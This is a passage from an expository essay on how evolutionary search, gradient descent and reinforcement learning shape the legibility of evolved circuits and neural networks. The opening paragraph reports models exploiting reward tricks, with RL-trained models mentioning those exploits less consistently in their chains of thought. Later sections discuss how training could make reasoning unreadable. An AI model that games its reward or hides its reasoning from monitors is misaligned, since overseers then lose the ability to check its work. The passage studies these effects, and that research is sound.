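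When the optimized models exploited the reward often, the evolved instructions usually spelled out the trick, while the chains of thought of the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. In most of these runs, the researchers had told the second model to look for exploits, but a smaller comparison without that request gave a similar result. They had also deliberately chosen tricks that need no written reasoning. The evolved instructions had to describe the trick in words for the unchanged model to follow it, whereas reinforcement learning could build it into the parameters, so the model could use it without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

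## Experiments that change the conditions or the costs of evolution

Researchers can change a test to stop an exploit, but also to find out what makes evolved designs fragile or hard to read. To do this, they run a search twice, changing one condition, and compare the results. Some have varied the environment in which candidates have to work. Others have varied the goal, penalized connections, or let people pick the candidates they liked.

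### One circuit in several places

Thompson's tone circuit lost some accuracy when he moved it to another part of its chip, so he proposed testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures. Thompson and Layzell (2000) did this in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues write in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* that such tests "met with some success", and they also ran a simpler comparison.

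The chip was a grid of 16 by 16 configurable transistors, and the evolved circuit steered a small wheeled robot around obstacles. In ten runs, the circuits used only the top half of the chip. All ten runs produced good controllers, but every controller failed when the researchers moved it to the bottom half. One made the robot spin on the spot. In ten more runs, the program chose at random before each trial whether to load the circuit into the top or the bottom half, and all ten produced controllers that worked in both.

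The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that circuit A exploits a quirk of the top half, so it scores 100 there and 20 in the bottom half, while circuit B scores 90 in both. If every trial takes place in the top half, A wins. If half the trials take place in each, A averages only 60. Garvie and colleagues also gave more weight to a circuit's worst trials:

F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ i · fᵢ

Here N is the number of trials and fᵢ is the i-th best score. With six trials, the worst score counts six times as much as the best, so A's score falls to about 43 while B's stays at 90. A mutation that makes a circuit depend on the quirk now lowers its score instead of raising it. The researchers don't need to know what the quirk is, as long as they vary the thing that has it.

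Even when a test is varied, evolved circuits can depend on anything the test does not vary. Garvie and colleagues had only one chip, so their circuits could have relied on something that both halves of the chip shared.

In the same team's early attempts to evolve circuits that recognize spoken words, some circuits unexpectedly scored better the more often they were tested, most likely because stray charge built up in the chip. These circuits took over the population until a new variant happened to discharge the chip, and all the circuits' scores dropped. The researchers then loaded random configurations onto the chip between tests so that no circuit could depend on the charge. All the circuits that evolved afterwards kept their fitness over long tests.

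Another option is to let evolution repair a circuit after conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a simulated AND gate that had evolved for 27 °C and deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C. Further evolution at the higher temperature largely restored it. This produces a new circuit for each set of conditions, whereas testing circuits under varied conditions as they evolve can produce one that works in all of them.

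### Simulations with deliberate noise

Robots raise a similar problem. It takes too long to try thousands of controllers on a real robot, but every simulation contains errors, and evolution finds controllers that depend on those errors. In the late 1990s, Nick Jakobi, a researcher at Sussex, proposed "minimal simulations" as a solution. The designer lists the few features of the world that the behaviour requires. The simulation varies these slightly from trial to trial, so a controller has to tolerate small inaccuracies. It varies everything else so widely that no controller can benefit from relying on it.

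In one of Jakobi's tasks, a robot drove down a corridor with a lamp on one side and had to turn towards that side at a junction. The simulation was crude, but its crude parts changed from trial to trial, so a controller that relied on them would have done badly. The evolved controllers also worked on a real robot.

Garvie and colleagues used noise in much the same way when they evolved circuits that guide a robot by camera to a coloured target. The simulation moved each obstacle by up to 3 cm between trials and varied its colour by up to 20 percent. It also hid everything above the arena wall from the robot, so that controllers could not use a lamp or a window as a landmark. On the real robot, the three controllers they measured kept 93 to 96 percent of their simulated fitness.

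Researchers in reinforcement learning call this method domain randomization. In 2018, OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to turn a block with a robot hand, while friction, weights, colours and other features varied at random. The network could then control a real hand. A behaviour that earns reward at only one level of friction goes unrewarded at the others, so on average training does not strengthen it. The same argument applies to the transistor circuits, although the search method differs.

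### Whether robust circuits are easier to read

Thompson's tone circuit was hard to explain because its timing depended on some physical effect that its logic diagram left out. A robust circuit should be easier to explain in one respect, because an explanation of a circuit that works on many chips can ignore the peculiarities of each one. But the circuit may still use an unknown effect common to all chips of that type, and varied tests don't discourage tangled wiring.

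Garvie and colleagues analysed two of their controllers, both evolved with noisy trials but in a fixed place on the chip. They simulated each circuit and removed cells as long as the outputs stayed almost the same. Then they set transistors permanently on or off where they could, and treated the ones that stayed on as resistors.

For the obstacle-avoiding circuit, this left 167 of the 256 cells and finally a network of only ten resistors. Its operation is easy to follow. An obstacle on the left slows the right wheel, so the robot turns right, and an obstacle in front or on the right slows the left wheel. When the researchers fixed the transistors on the real chip in the same way, the robot still avoided obstacles, but more slowly and by less efficient routes.

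The circuit that finds a target in a maze was harder to simplify, and four of its transistors could not be held fixed. With the others held fixed on the real chip, the robot found the target from all but one quarter of the arena. The version made entirely of resistors succeeded only from the easiest quarter. In both cases, a short explanation accounted for the main behaviour but not for the finer adjustments evolution had added.

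The researchers did not analyse the circuits that worked in both halves of the chip, so it is unclear whether those were simpler. They suggest making future circuits easier to analyse by rewarding small ones during evolution, a form of parsimony pressure.

### Goals that change in parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), looked for conditions that favour modularity. Networks in living things tend to be modular, but evolved circuits usually aren't. Kashtan and Alon suspected that living things become modular because their environments change in a particular way.

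They tested this idea with circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. The circuits had four inputs, x, y, z and w, and two possible goals:

Goal 1: (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

Goal 2: (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Both goals therefore require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results. The goal stayed the same in some runs and switched every 20 generations in others.

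The fixed goal produced working circuits that were mostly not modular. With the alternating goals, the circuits evolved one part for each comparison and a third part that combined the results. When the goal switched, only the third part had to change, so the population soon adapted. A circuit that mixes the two comparisons may do equally well on one goal, but it needs many more mutations to reach the other.

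Researchers usually measure modularity with a number called Q. They divide the network into modules and calculate

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

L is the number of connections in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside module s, and dₛ is the number of connection ends at that module's nodes. The first term is the share of connections inside the module, and the second is the share expected there by chance. The network's Q is the highest value that any division into modules gives.

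Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total, three of them inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven of the 14 connection ends, so Q is 2 · (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If each corner of one triangle is connected to a different corner of the other, there are nine connections and Q falls to about 0.17. Kashtan and Alon rescaled Q so that random networks score 0 and the most modular possible networks score 1, so their figures can't be compared directly with unscaled values.

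A high Q shows that a network has parts, which gives a reader places to start, but each part may still be hard to understand.

### A price on connections

Modules can also evolve without a changing goal. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson kept the goal fixed and penalized connections, since real nerves and wires require material and energy. Their neural networks received an image with four pixels on the left and four on the right. The correct answer was yes only if each side showed one of a set of patterns.

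Networks selected for performance alone had a typical modularity score (Q) of 0.18. When selection also favoured a lower connection cost, Q rose to 0.42. In 56 percent of these runs, the network split into left and right parts, which never happened with selection for performance alone. The modular networks also adapted faster when the task changed so that a pattern on either side was enough.

The task was well suited to this result because its two sides can be processed separately until the last step, so almost any earlier connection between them is wasted. In a task like the multiplier, where shared signals save gates, the connection penalty could instead make the circuit harder to read. Its effect on legibility probably depends on whether the task itself divides into separate parts.

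A charge for connections is easy to add to gradient descent, because it is one more quantity to minimize. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark did this in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), which introduced brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position in space and minimized

task error + λ · Σ dᵢⱼ · |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the price. Long connections cost more than short ones. From time to time, the procedure also swaps neurons if this shortens the wiring. In small networks trained on mathematical formulas and similar tasks, modules became visible in a simple drawing of the weights.

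Changing goals might not have the same effect on gradient descent. In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, modular circuits had an advantage because a few mutations could adapt them to the new goal. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at every step, so the number of changes needed matters less. Gradient descent might also settle on a compromise between the two goals.

### Language models with most weights removed

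*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applies a stricter version of this idea to small language models. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every neuron in a layer affects every neuron in the next. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron kept only a few connections.

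The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do each of several simple tasks. These parts were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled a part and left the rest of the network intact, performance on its task dropped severely, which showed that the full network depended on that part.

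For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A larger model can make up for the lost capability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In a dense model, one weight can do different things in many computations, so it usually has no single function that can be described. In the sparse models, the weights set to zero need no explanation, and a substantial share of the remaining weights each had a describable function.

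This is deliberate legibility pressure on the mechanism, whereas the connection penalty in Clune's experiment was meant to explain biology. It shows that gradient descent can produce more readable networks when training favours them, and how resource-intensive this currently is for language models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments so far suggest that searches produce tangled designs unless something pushes them toward cleaner ones. Evolution may not be especially prone to this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a case where an evolved network was cleaner than one trained by gradient descent.

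The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received 15 altered offspring. Users could publish a result, and others could continue from it. A small neural network produced each picture by computing the colour of every point from its position. Any neuron's signal can be drawn in the same way, so a set of pictures can show the whole mechanism.

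One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a copy of this layered network random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 updates, the two skulls looked identical.

The two networks are organized differently inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's organization a fractured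 entangled representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured networks, possibly including large language models.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V, to show why two networks with the same output can differ in this way. One network could compute the distance from zero and multiply it by a single weight k. Another could use a weight a for positive numbers and a separate weight b for negative ones. When all the weights are 1, the networks produce identical outputs. But changing k to 1.2 makes both arms of the V steeper, while changing a to 1.2 affects only the right arm.

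Kumar and colleagues did the same with the skulls by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in ways that had no recognizable meaning. Comparisons with a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side.

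The trained network might have been just as orderly as the evolved one, but with each feature spread over many neurons. To check this, the researchers recombined each layer's signals along their main directions of variation, which made the patterns only slightly more regular. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still lost its shape. These results make a hidden order less likely but do not rule out every way of recombining the signals.

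Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on a changed pattern in one part of their range and then back on the original, and measured how much performance deteriorated over the rest of the range. When the changes fitted their organization, networks with unified representations deteriorated substantially less. A sudden large change of slope could destroy the symmetry even in a network hand-built to have it.

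### The influence of the human choices

The Picbreeder skull shows that evolution need not produce an opaque mechanism. The two networks differ in more than the search method, so comparing them does not establish that evolution is better than gradient descent. Gradient descent trained one network to match a fixed picture, while Picbreeder users evolved the other with no common goal, choosing images they found interesting.

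Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already separated these two factors. For each of six Picbreeder images, they ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm 20 times, using a score for similarity to the image instead of human choices. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

| Image | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
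|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 0 | 57 | none succeeded |

Picbreeder users reached the skull in 74 generations, through pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. None of these looks much like a skull, so a score for similarity would have rejected them. Such a score rewards small local corrections instead, each of which adds a little structure. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect evolution to produce fractured networks too when it selects for a fixed goal.

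The larger networks are only indirect evidence of this, because Woolley and Stanley measured the networks' size and not how orderly they were. The algorithm also adds neurons and connections as it runs, and the successful runs needed 3,774 generations on average to match the simple pattern, which came from the first generation of a Picbreeder session. Some of the extra structure may therefore reflect the longer search.

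The human choices also amount to legibility pressure. Picbreeder users never saw the networks, but they favoured symmetry and recognizable objects, and they kept breeding from pictures whose offspring were interesting. A network whose mutations widen a mouth or thin a stem has more appealing offspring than one whose mutations produce noise, so users were indirectly selecting mechanisms that change in ways people can understand. Picbreeder is therefore a poor example of evolution without legibility pressure.

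*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), by Earle and colleagues, replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images. The researchers examined one skull network from this version. Unlike changes to the gradient-trained network, changes to this network's weights gave fairly smooth variations that mostly still looked like skulls. But this network did not have separate controls for features such as the mouth or the eyes. One skull is limited evidence. The AI models were also trained on human material, so the experiment did not entirely remove human preferences.

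### What gradient descent can reach

Other researchers have asked whether gradient descent can find the cleaner networks under better conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its adjustable weights to random values and trained it. Some neurons developed symmetrical patterns, though the result was fragile. The wiring that evolution had found therefore accounted for part of the order.

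Do and colleagues also started from dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more regular. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the effect depended on which connections remained. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture. To score the networks, the researchers changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object, a method they acknowledge is imperfect.

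Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a network both to do its task and to keep its internal signals easy to compress, while a second network learned to compress and reconstruct those signals. Regular patterns compress well, so the training favours them. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular patterns than one trained normally.

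The method also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic on remainders. Such models often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the compression term, the transformer reached 99 percent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. These results suggest that a suitable training objective may be enough to produce cleaner networks, although Kumar and colleagues had suggested that this might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder.

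The main doubt about the fractured representation hypothesis is the small scale of its evidence. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a "toy domain", and their detailed comparison covers three pictures. Do and colleagues object that these pictures came from a process that people curated. A compact network drew each one, so a clean solution was guaranteed to exist and the evolved network effectively had an advantage. Do and colleagues therefore applied their own method to other images, where it still produced regular features, though less clearly for complicated scenes.

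The evidence from language models is more indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. This suggests it did not use one general method of addition. GPT-4 got such questions right, which could mean it had unified its methods or had learned enough separate ones.

A language model is also trained on far more examples of each regularity than a network that learns a single picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on a great many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical, and they leave that experiment to future work.

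## What each kind of search can detect, and where it starts

Comparing the two skull networks could not isolate the effect of the search method. Comparing the update rules is more informative. Evolution strategies are a form of evolutionary search for neural networks, and their formula is very similar to that of the policy gradient, the rule behind most reinforcement learning of language models. The two differ in where the randomness enters, and this affects which features of the real world each can use.

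### Two update rules

An evolution strategy makes n randomly altered copies of a network, tests each one, and combines the results into a single step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule:

θ ← θ + α · 1/(nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old θ. The perturbation εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ sets the size of the perturbations, Fᵢ is the score of the network with parameters θ + σεᵢ, and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

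Suppose a network has one parameter, σ is 0.1, and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. If the copies score 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 0.5, which is the slope of the score between the two tested points, so the parameter rises by 0.5α.

The policy gradient leaves the parameters alone while the model makes its attempts, and relies on the randomness in what the model writes:

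θ ← θ + α · 1/n · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the text of the i-th attempt, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives it. The advantage Aᵢ is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward. The gradient ∇ log p(yᵢ) lists how fast log p(yᵢ) changes as each parameter increases. Backpropagation calculates this list by working backwards through the network, one operation at a time.

Suppose a model has a single parameter z and answers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and B otherwise. The probability of A is currently 0.2, and only A is correct, so A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. If one of five attempts gives A, the average reward is 0.2, and subtracting it from each reward gives an advantage of 0.8 for A and −0.2 for each B. The slope of the log-probability with respect to z is also 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The average product of advantage and slope is (0.8 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.2 · 0.2)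 / 5 = 0.16, so with learning rate α, z rises by 0.16α and A becomes more likely.

Neither formula contains a derivative of the score or the reward. The test can be a program, a simulated world or a person, because the update uses only the number it returns. Both methods can therefore exploit any flaw in the test that raises this number, as the genetic algorithms did when they produced falling creatures and empty lists.

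Where a search adds randomness still affects what it finds. When Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, evolution strategies produced gaits such as walking sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with a policy gradient method. Evolution strategies also improve the average score of many randomly perturbed networks. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) stresses that they therefore do more than approximate a gradient. A network scores well on this average only if slightly altered versions of it also work. Thompson similarly suspected that his algorithm favoured circuits that mutations seldom harm.

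### A linear network that was not linear

The ∇ in the policy gradient is the part that matters for a comparison with Thompson's chip. Backpropagation calculates this gradient from the textbook derivative of each operation in the network, as if the computer did exact arithmetic. An evolution strategy only runs the network and records the score, so anything the hardware does to the numbers can affect the result.

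Computers usually store a network's numbers in a floating-point format, as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. In the common 32-bit version, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software rounds anything smaller to zero, so the order of addition can change the result. If m is this smallest number, 2.5m − 1.6m + m should equal 1.9m. Combining the first two terms first gives 0.9m, which rounds to 0 and leaves m. Combining the last two first gives −0.6m, which rounds to 0 and leaves 2.5m.

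OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, shows that a network can use this rounding. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one, so ordinary networks put a nonlinear function after each layer. Foerster left these functions out of a three-layer network and scaled its signals down to the range where rounding to zero matters. The task was to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

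| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | over 99% | 96.7% |

Backpropagation treated the layers as linear, so its derivatives did not account for rounding. Evolution strategies kept weight changes that improved the score, including those that worked only because some signals were rounded to zero. This is a digital counterpart of Thompson's circuit, whose timing depended on an effect missing from its logic diagram.

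Foerster knew about the rounding and moved the signals into the range it affects, so the experiment does not show how often a search would find such an effect unaided. The effect is also much easier to study than Thompson's, because the rounding rule is public and anyone can recompute every step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) has since applied evolution strategies to a language model that computes only with integers.

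### Rewards from real machines

Hardware can also have some effect on reinforcement learning of language models, because the text that earns the reward is generated on a real machine. Developers usually generate the attempts with an inference engine, a program built for speed, and calculate the gradients with a separate training program. Even with the same weights, the two programs can compute slightly different probabilities, because they round at different points or add numbers in a different order. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example of the effect of order in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

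These differences add up over a long text and depend on the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps fewer digits.

Small differences in rounding between the training program and the inference engine can ruin a training run. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, trained four Qwen models in BF16 with default settings, and all four improved for a while and then lost accuracy. The collapse did not occur when the training program rounded in the same places as the inference engine. Aligning just the part of the network that encodes token positions was enough to prevent it. For one of the models, this alignment reduced the measured mismatch at fixed weights by only 3.4 percent.

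Marek and Ryabinin explain the instability by splitting the expected update at each point of the text into two parts:

E[R · s] = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

R is the reward, or the advantage if the method subtracts an average. The score s is ∇ log p for the chosen token, as the training program calculates it, and the averages are over tokens chosen by the inference engine. The covariance is the useful part because it measures which tokens go with higher rewards. If the two programs assign the same probabilities, E[s] is zero and only the covariance remains. If they don't, the first term, E[R]E[s], pulls the training program's probabilities towards the engine's wherever the expected reward is positive, even if the choice of token doesn't affect the reward. The engine then receives the new weights, so its probabilities also move, and the error can grow from step to step.

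Researchers disagree about how the mismatch develops. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found that the numerical part stays roughly constant, while a second part grows when the engine runs on outdated weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is not constant, because smaller updates suppress it. The two findings may describe different stages of training. Li and colleagues kept their runs to 40 steps to measure models before any collapse, whereas Ke and colleagues saw the numerical mismatch rise as their models failed.

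The usual remedies correct the training program for the engine's errors. *Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's performance in the inference engine as what training should improve, because people will use the model through that engine. The engine cannot calculate a gradient, so the training program supplies only a substitute. The method records the engine's internal signals and inserts them into the training program before that program calculates the gradient. On Sokoban puzzles, with an engine that rounded heavily, this method combined with a rule for discounting badly matched tokens scored 55.9 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for Marek and Ryabinin's correction.

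Hardware effects can thus influence a language model through its rewards. Suppose a rounding error makes the engine choose an unlikely word, and the word leads to a correct answer. The policy gradient will make that word more likely, but it will change the weights as if the arithmetic were exact. An evolution strategy could also keep a change that makes the rounding error happen again. The observed effects of the mismatch were instability and lost accuracy, not a network that computes with its rounding errors. Even if a gradient-trained model is very tangled, an analyst can reasonably start by assuming that it works through the operations written in its code.

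### When evolution follows the gradient

With small enough mutations, evolution and gradient descent can arrive at the same network. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a very simple form of evolution. Their method adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each parameter of a single network, then undoes the changes if the error increases.

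When mutations are tiny, about half of them reduce the error. Movements in directions that do not affect the error cancel out on average, while movements that reduce it do not, because the method undoes their opposites. On average, the parameters x therefore move as

dx/dt = −(σ / √(2π)) · ∇U / |∇U|

where t counts the attempted mutations, U is the error, and ∇U / |∇U| is the direction in which the error rises fastest. This is gradient descent with a fixed step of about 0.4σ. If the method also accepts some harmful mutations, with a probability that falls exponentially with the damage, the average movement becomes ordinary gradient descent, which takes longer steps where the slope is steeper.

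A single run is far noisier than this average. One test network had 7,489 parameters, so a typical mutation was about 87σ long, of which only 0.4σ on average was progress. When Whitelam and colleagues averaged the parameters over 100 runs, they got essentially the network that gradient descent had produced.

The proof requires near-zero mutations and an error that depends only on the parameters, with no randomness in the test. It does not cover crossover, populations whose members exchange material, or changes to the wiring. Thompson's experiment met none of these conditions. Its measurements were noisy, it used crossover in a population of 50, and changing one bit could rewire a cell. Sarkar and colleagues proved a related result for evolution strategies, which do combine many copies. In large networks, the update approaches the gradient if the perturbations shrink fast enough as the number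 of parameters grows.

Foerster's experiment is consistent with these results. Small mutations follow the slope of the error the machine actually produces, averaged over the range of the mutations, while backpropagation follows the slope the error would have in exact arithmetic. The two slopes are usually almost the same, but not in the network Foerster chose.

The label "evolution" therefore explains little by itself. Where the proof applies, evolved networks are on average no harder to read than trained ones, because they are the same networks. Any differences must come from large mutations, crossover, noise, effects that backpropagation leaves out, or where the search starts.

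### How much each search had to find

None of Thompson's 50 random starting circuits could do any part of the task, and the best one scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. The run tested about 250,000 of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible genotypes.

Each test returned a finely graded score, but selection used only the ranking. A ranking of 50 circuits carries at most log₂(50!), or about 214, bits, which is roughly four per circuit. The actual amount must have been lower, because many circuits were nearly identical and noise could change their order.

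A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and only when passes and failures are equally likely. If one attempt in a hundred passes, the reward carries about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. In one set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used eight attempts at each of 128 problems per update, so each update could draw on at most 1,024 bits. About 244 such updates use as many attempts as there were tests in Thompson's whole run.

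That single bit also scores the whole answer, which may be thousands of words long, without showing which words helped. A pass-or-fail signal would not have helped Thompson, whose search needed a graded score. It works for language models because the starting model already solves some of the problems. Olmo 3, for instance, had learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens before its reinforcement learning began. If it had learned only a hundredth of a bit from each token, it would still have learned 59 billion bits. It would take at least 59 billion pass-or-fail attempts to provide that much information.

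An evolved circuit has no readable ancestor, so we have no reason to expect readable structure unless the task or the parts favour it. A language model starts from human text, so reinforcement learning can make its reasoning unreadable only by changing habits it already has. The reward can do this even though it carries little information, because it only has to select among alternatives the model produces at random. Selecting a habit such as leaving out small words takes few bits.

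### New reasoning or old reasoning made more likely

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, however, the starting model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

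Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the starting version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. The researchers concluded that training makes existing lines of reasoning more likely and does not add new ones.

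They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the starting model's own most predictable answers. In these runs, at least, training seems to have favoured ordinary wording over strange wording. The comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

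Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. When the length limit was tight, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished its answer within it. With more room, most of the gain came from more often solving problems that the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after Yang subtracted the reverse cases. On 144 physics problems, only a trained model had succeeded, but just 3.5 percent of these successes held up when Yang sampled new answers or read the old ones.

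Other studies have found that training can make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, so the gains were not visible in the total. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the ProRL project, in which long training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult or unfamiliar tasks, while gains levelled off on others.

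Studies of the models' inner workings are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both may be correct, since a few new features can appear while one representation stays the same.

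Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. They first taught small networks to classify digits, showing some digits far more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Training on the common digits narrowed what the networks could do, while training on the rare ones widened it at first but gradually made the networks forget the common ones. The researchers think something similar happens in language models, with forgetting hiding the gains from hard problems where a model is already strong, and less to forget on unfamiliar tasks.

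Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the argument that a model which learns only from its own attempts cannot reinforce a text it has zero probability of producing. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense all such training is reweighting. And 256 failures don't prove that a solution was out of reach, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

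The size of the reweighting matters more in practice, because a large one can make a practically absent strategy common. Suppose a strategy requires six unusual choices, each with a probability of one in ten. The model will make all six once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to one half, it will make them once in 64 attempts. Training can raise the probabilities gradually only if some of the choices bring a reward before all six are in place, which Thompson's search also required.

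Settling the dispute would not show whether the reasoning stays readable, because pass@k counts the problems a model solves, and a model can solve the same problems in very different language. Yue and colleagues mention that the starting models often produced nonsensical responses when the prompt contained no worked examples. The starting models therefore already produce unreadable writing, which reinforcement learning can make more likely, and the mixture of languages in R1-Zero's reasoning was not necessarily new.

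### What a KL penalty can hold back

Written out for individual texts, the average reward minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ]

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, r(x) the reward and β the price of departure. The sum runs over all possible texts. To find the maximum, define a third model,

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log( π*(x) / π₀(x) ) + β · log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the first formula, π₀ cancels out:

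J(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π*(x) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

The same result holds for whole strategies if training can change how often a model uses a strategy but not how well the strategy works. The reward r is then the strategy's average reward, which for a pass-or-fail test is its success rate. If the starting model is a million times less likely to use an unreadable strategy than a readable one, the unreadable strategy's average reward must be higher by β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, for the two to become equally common.

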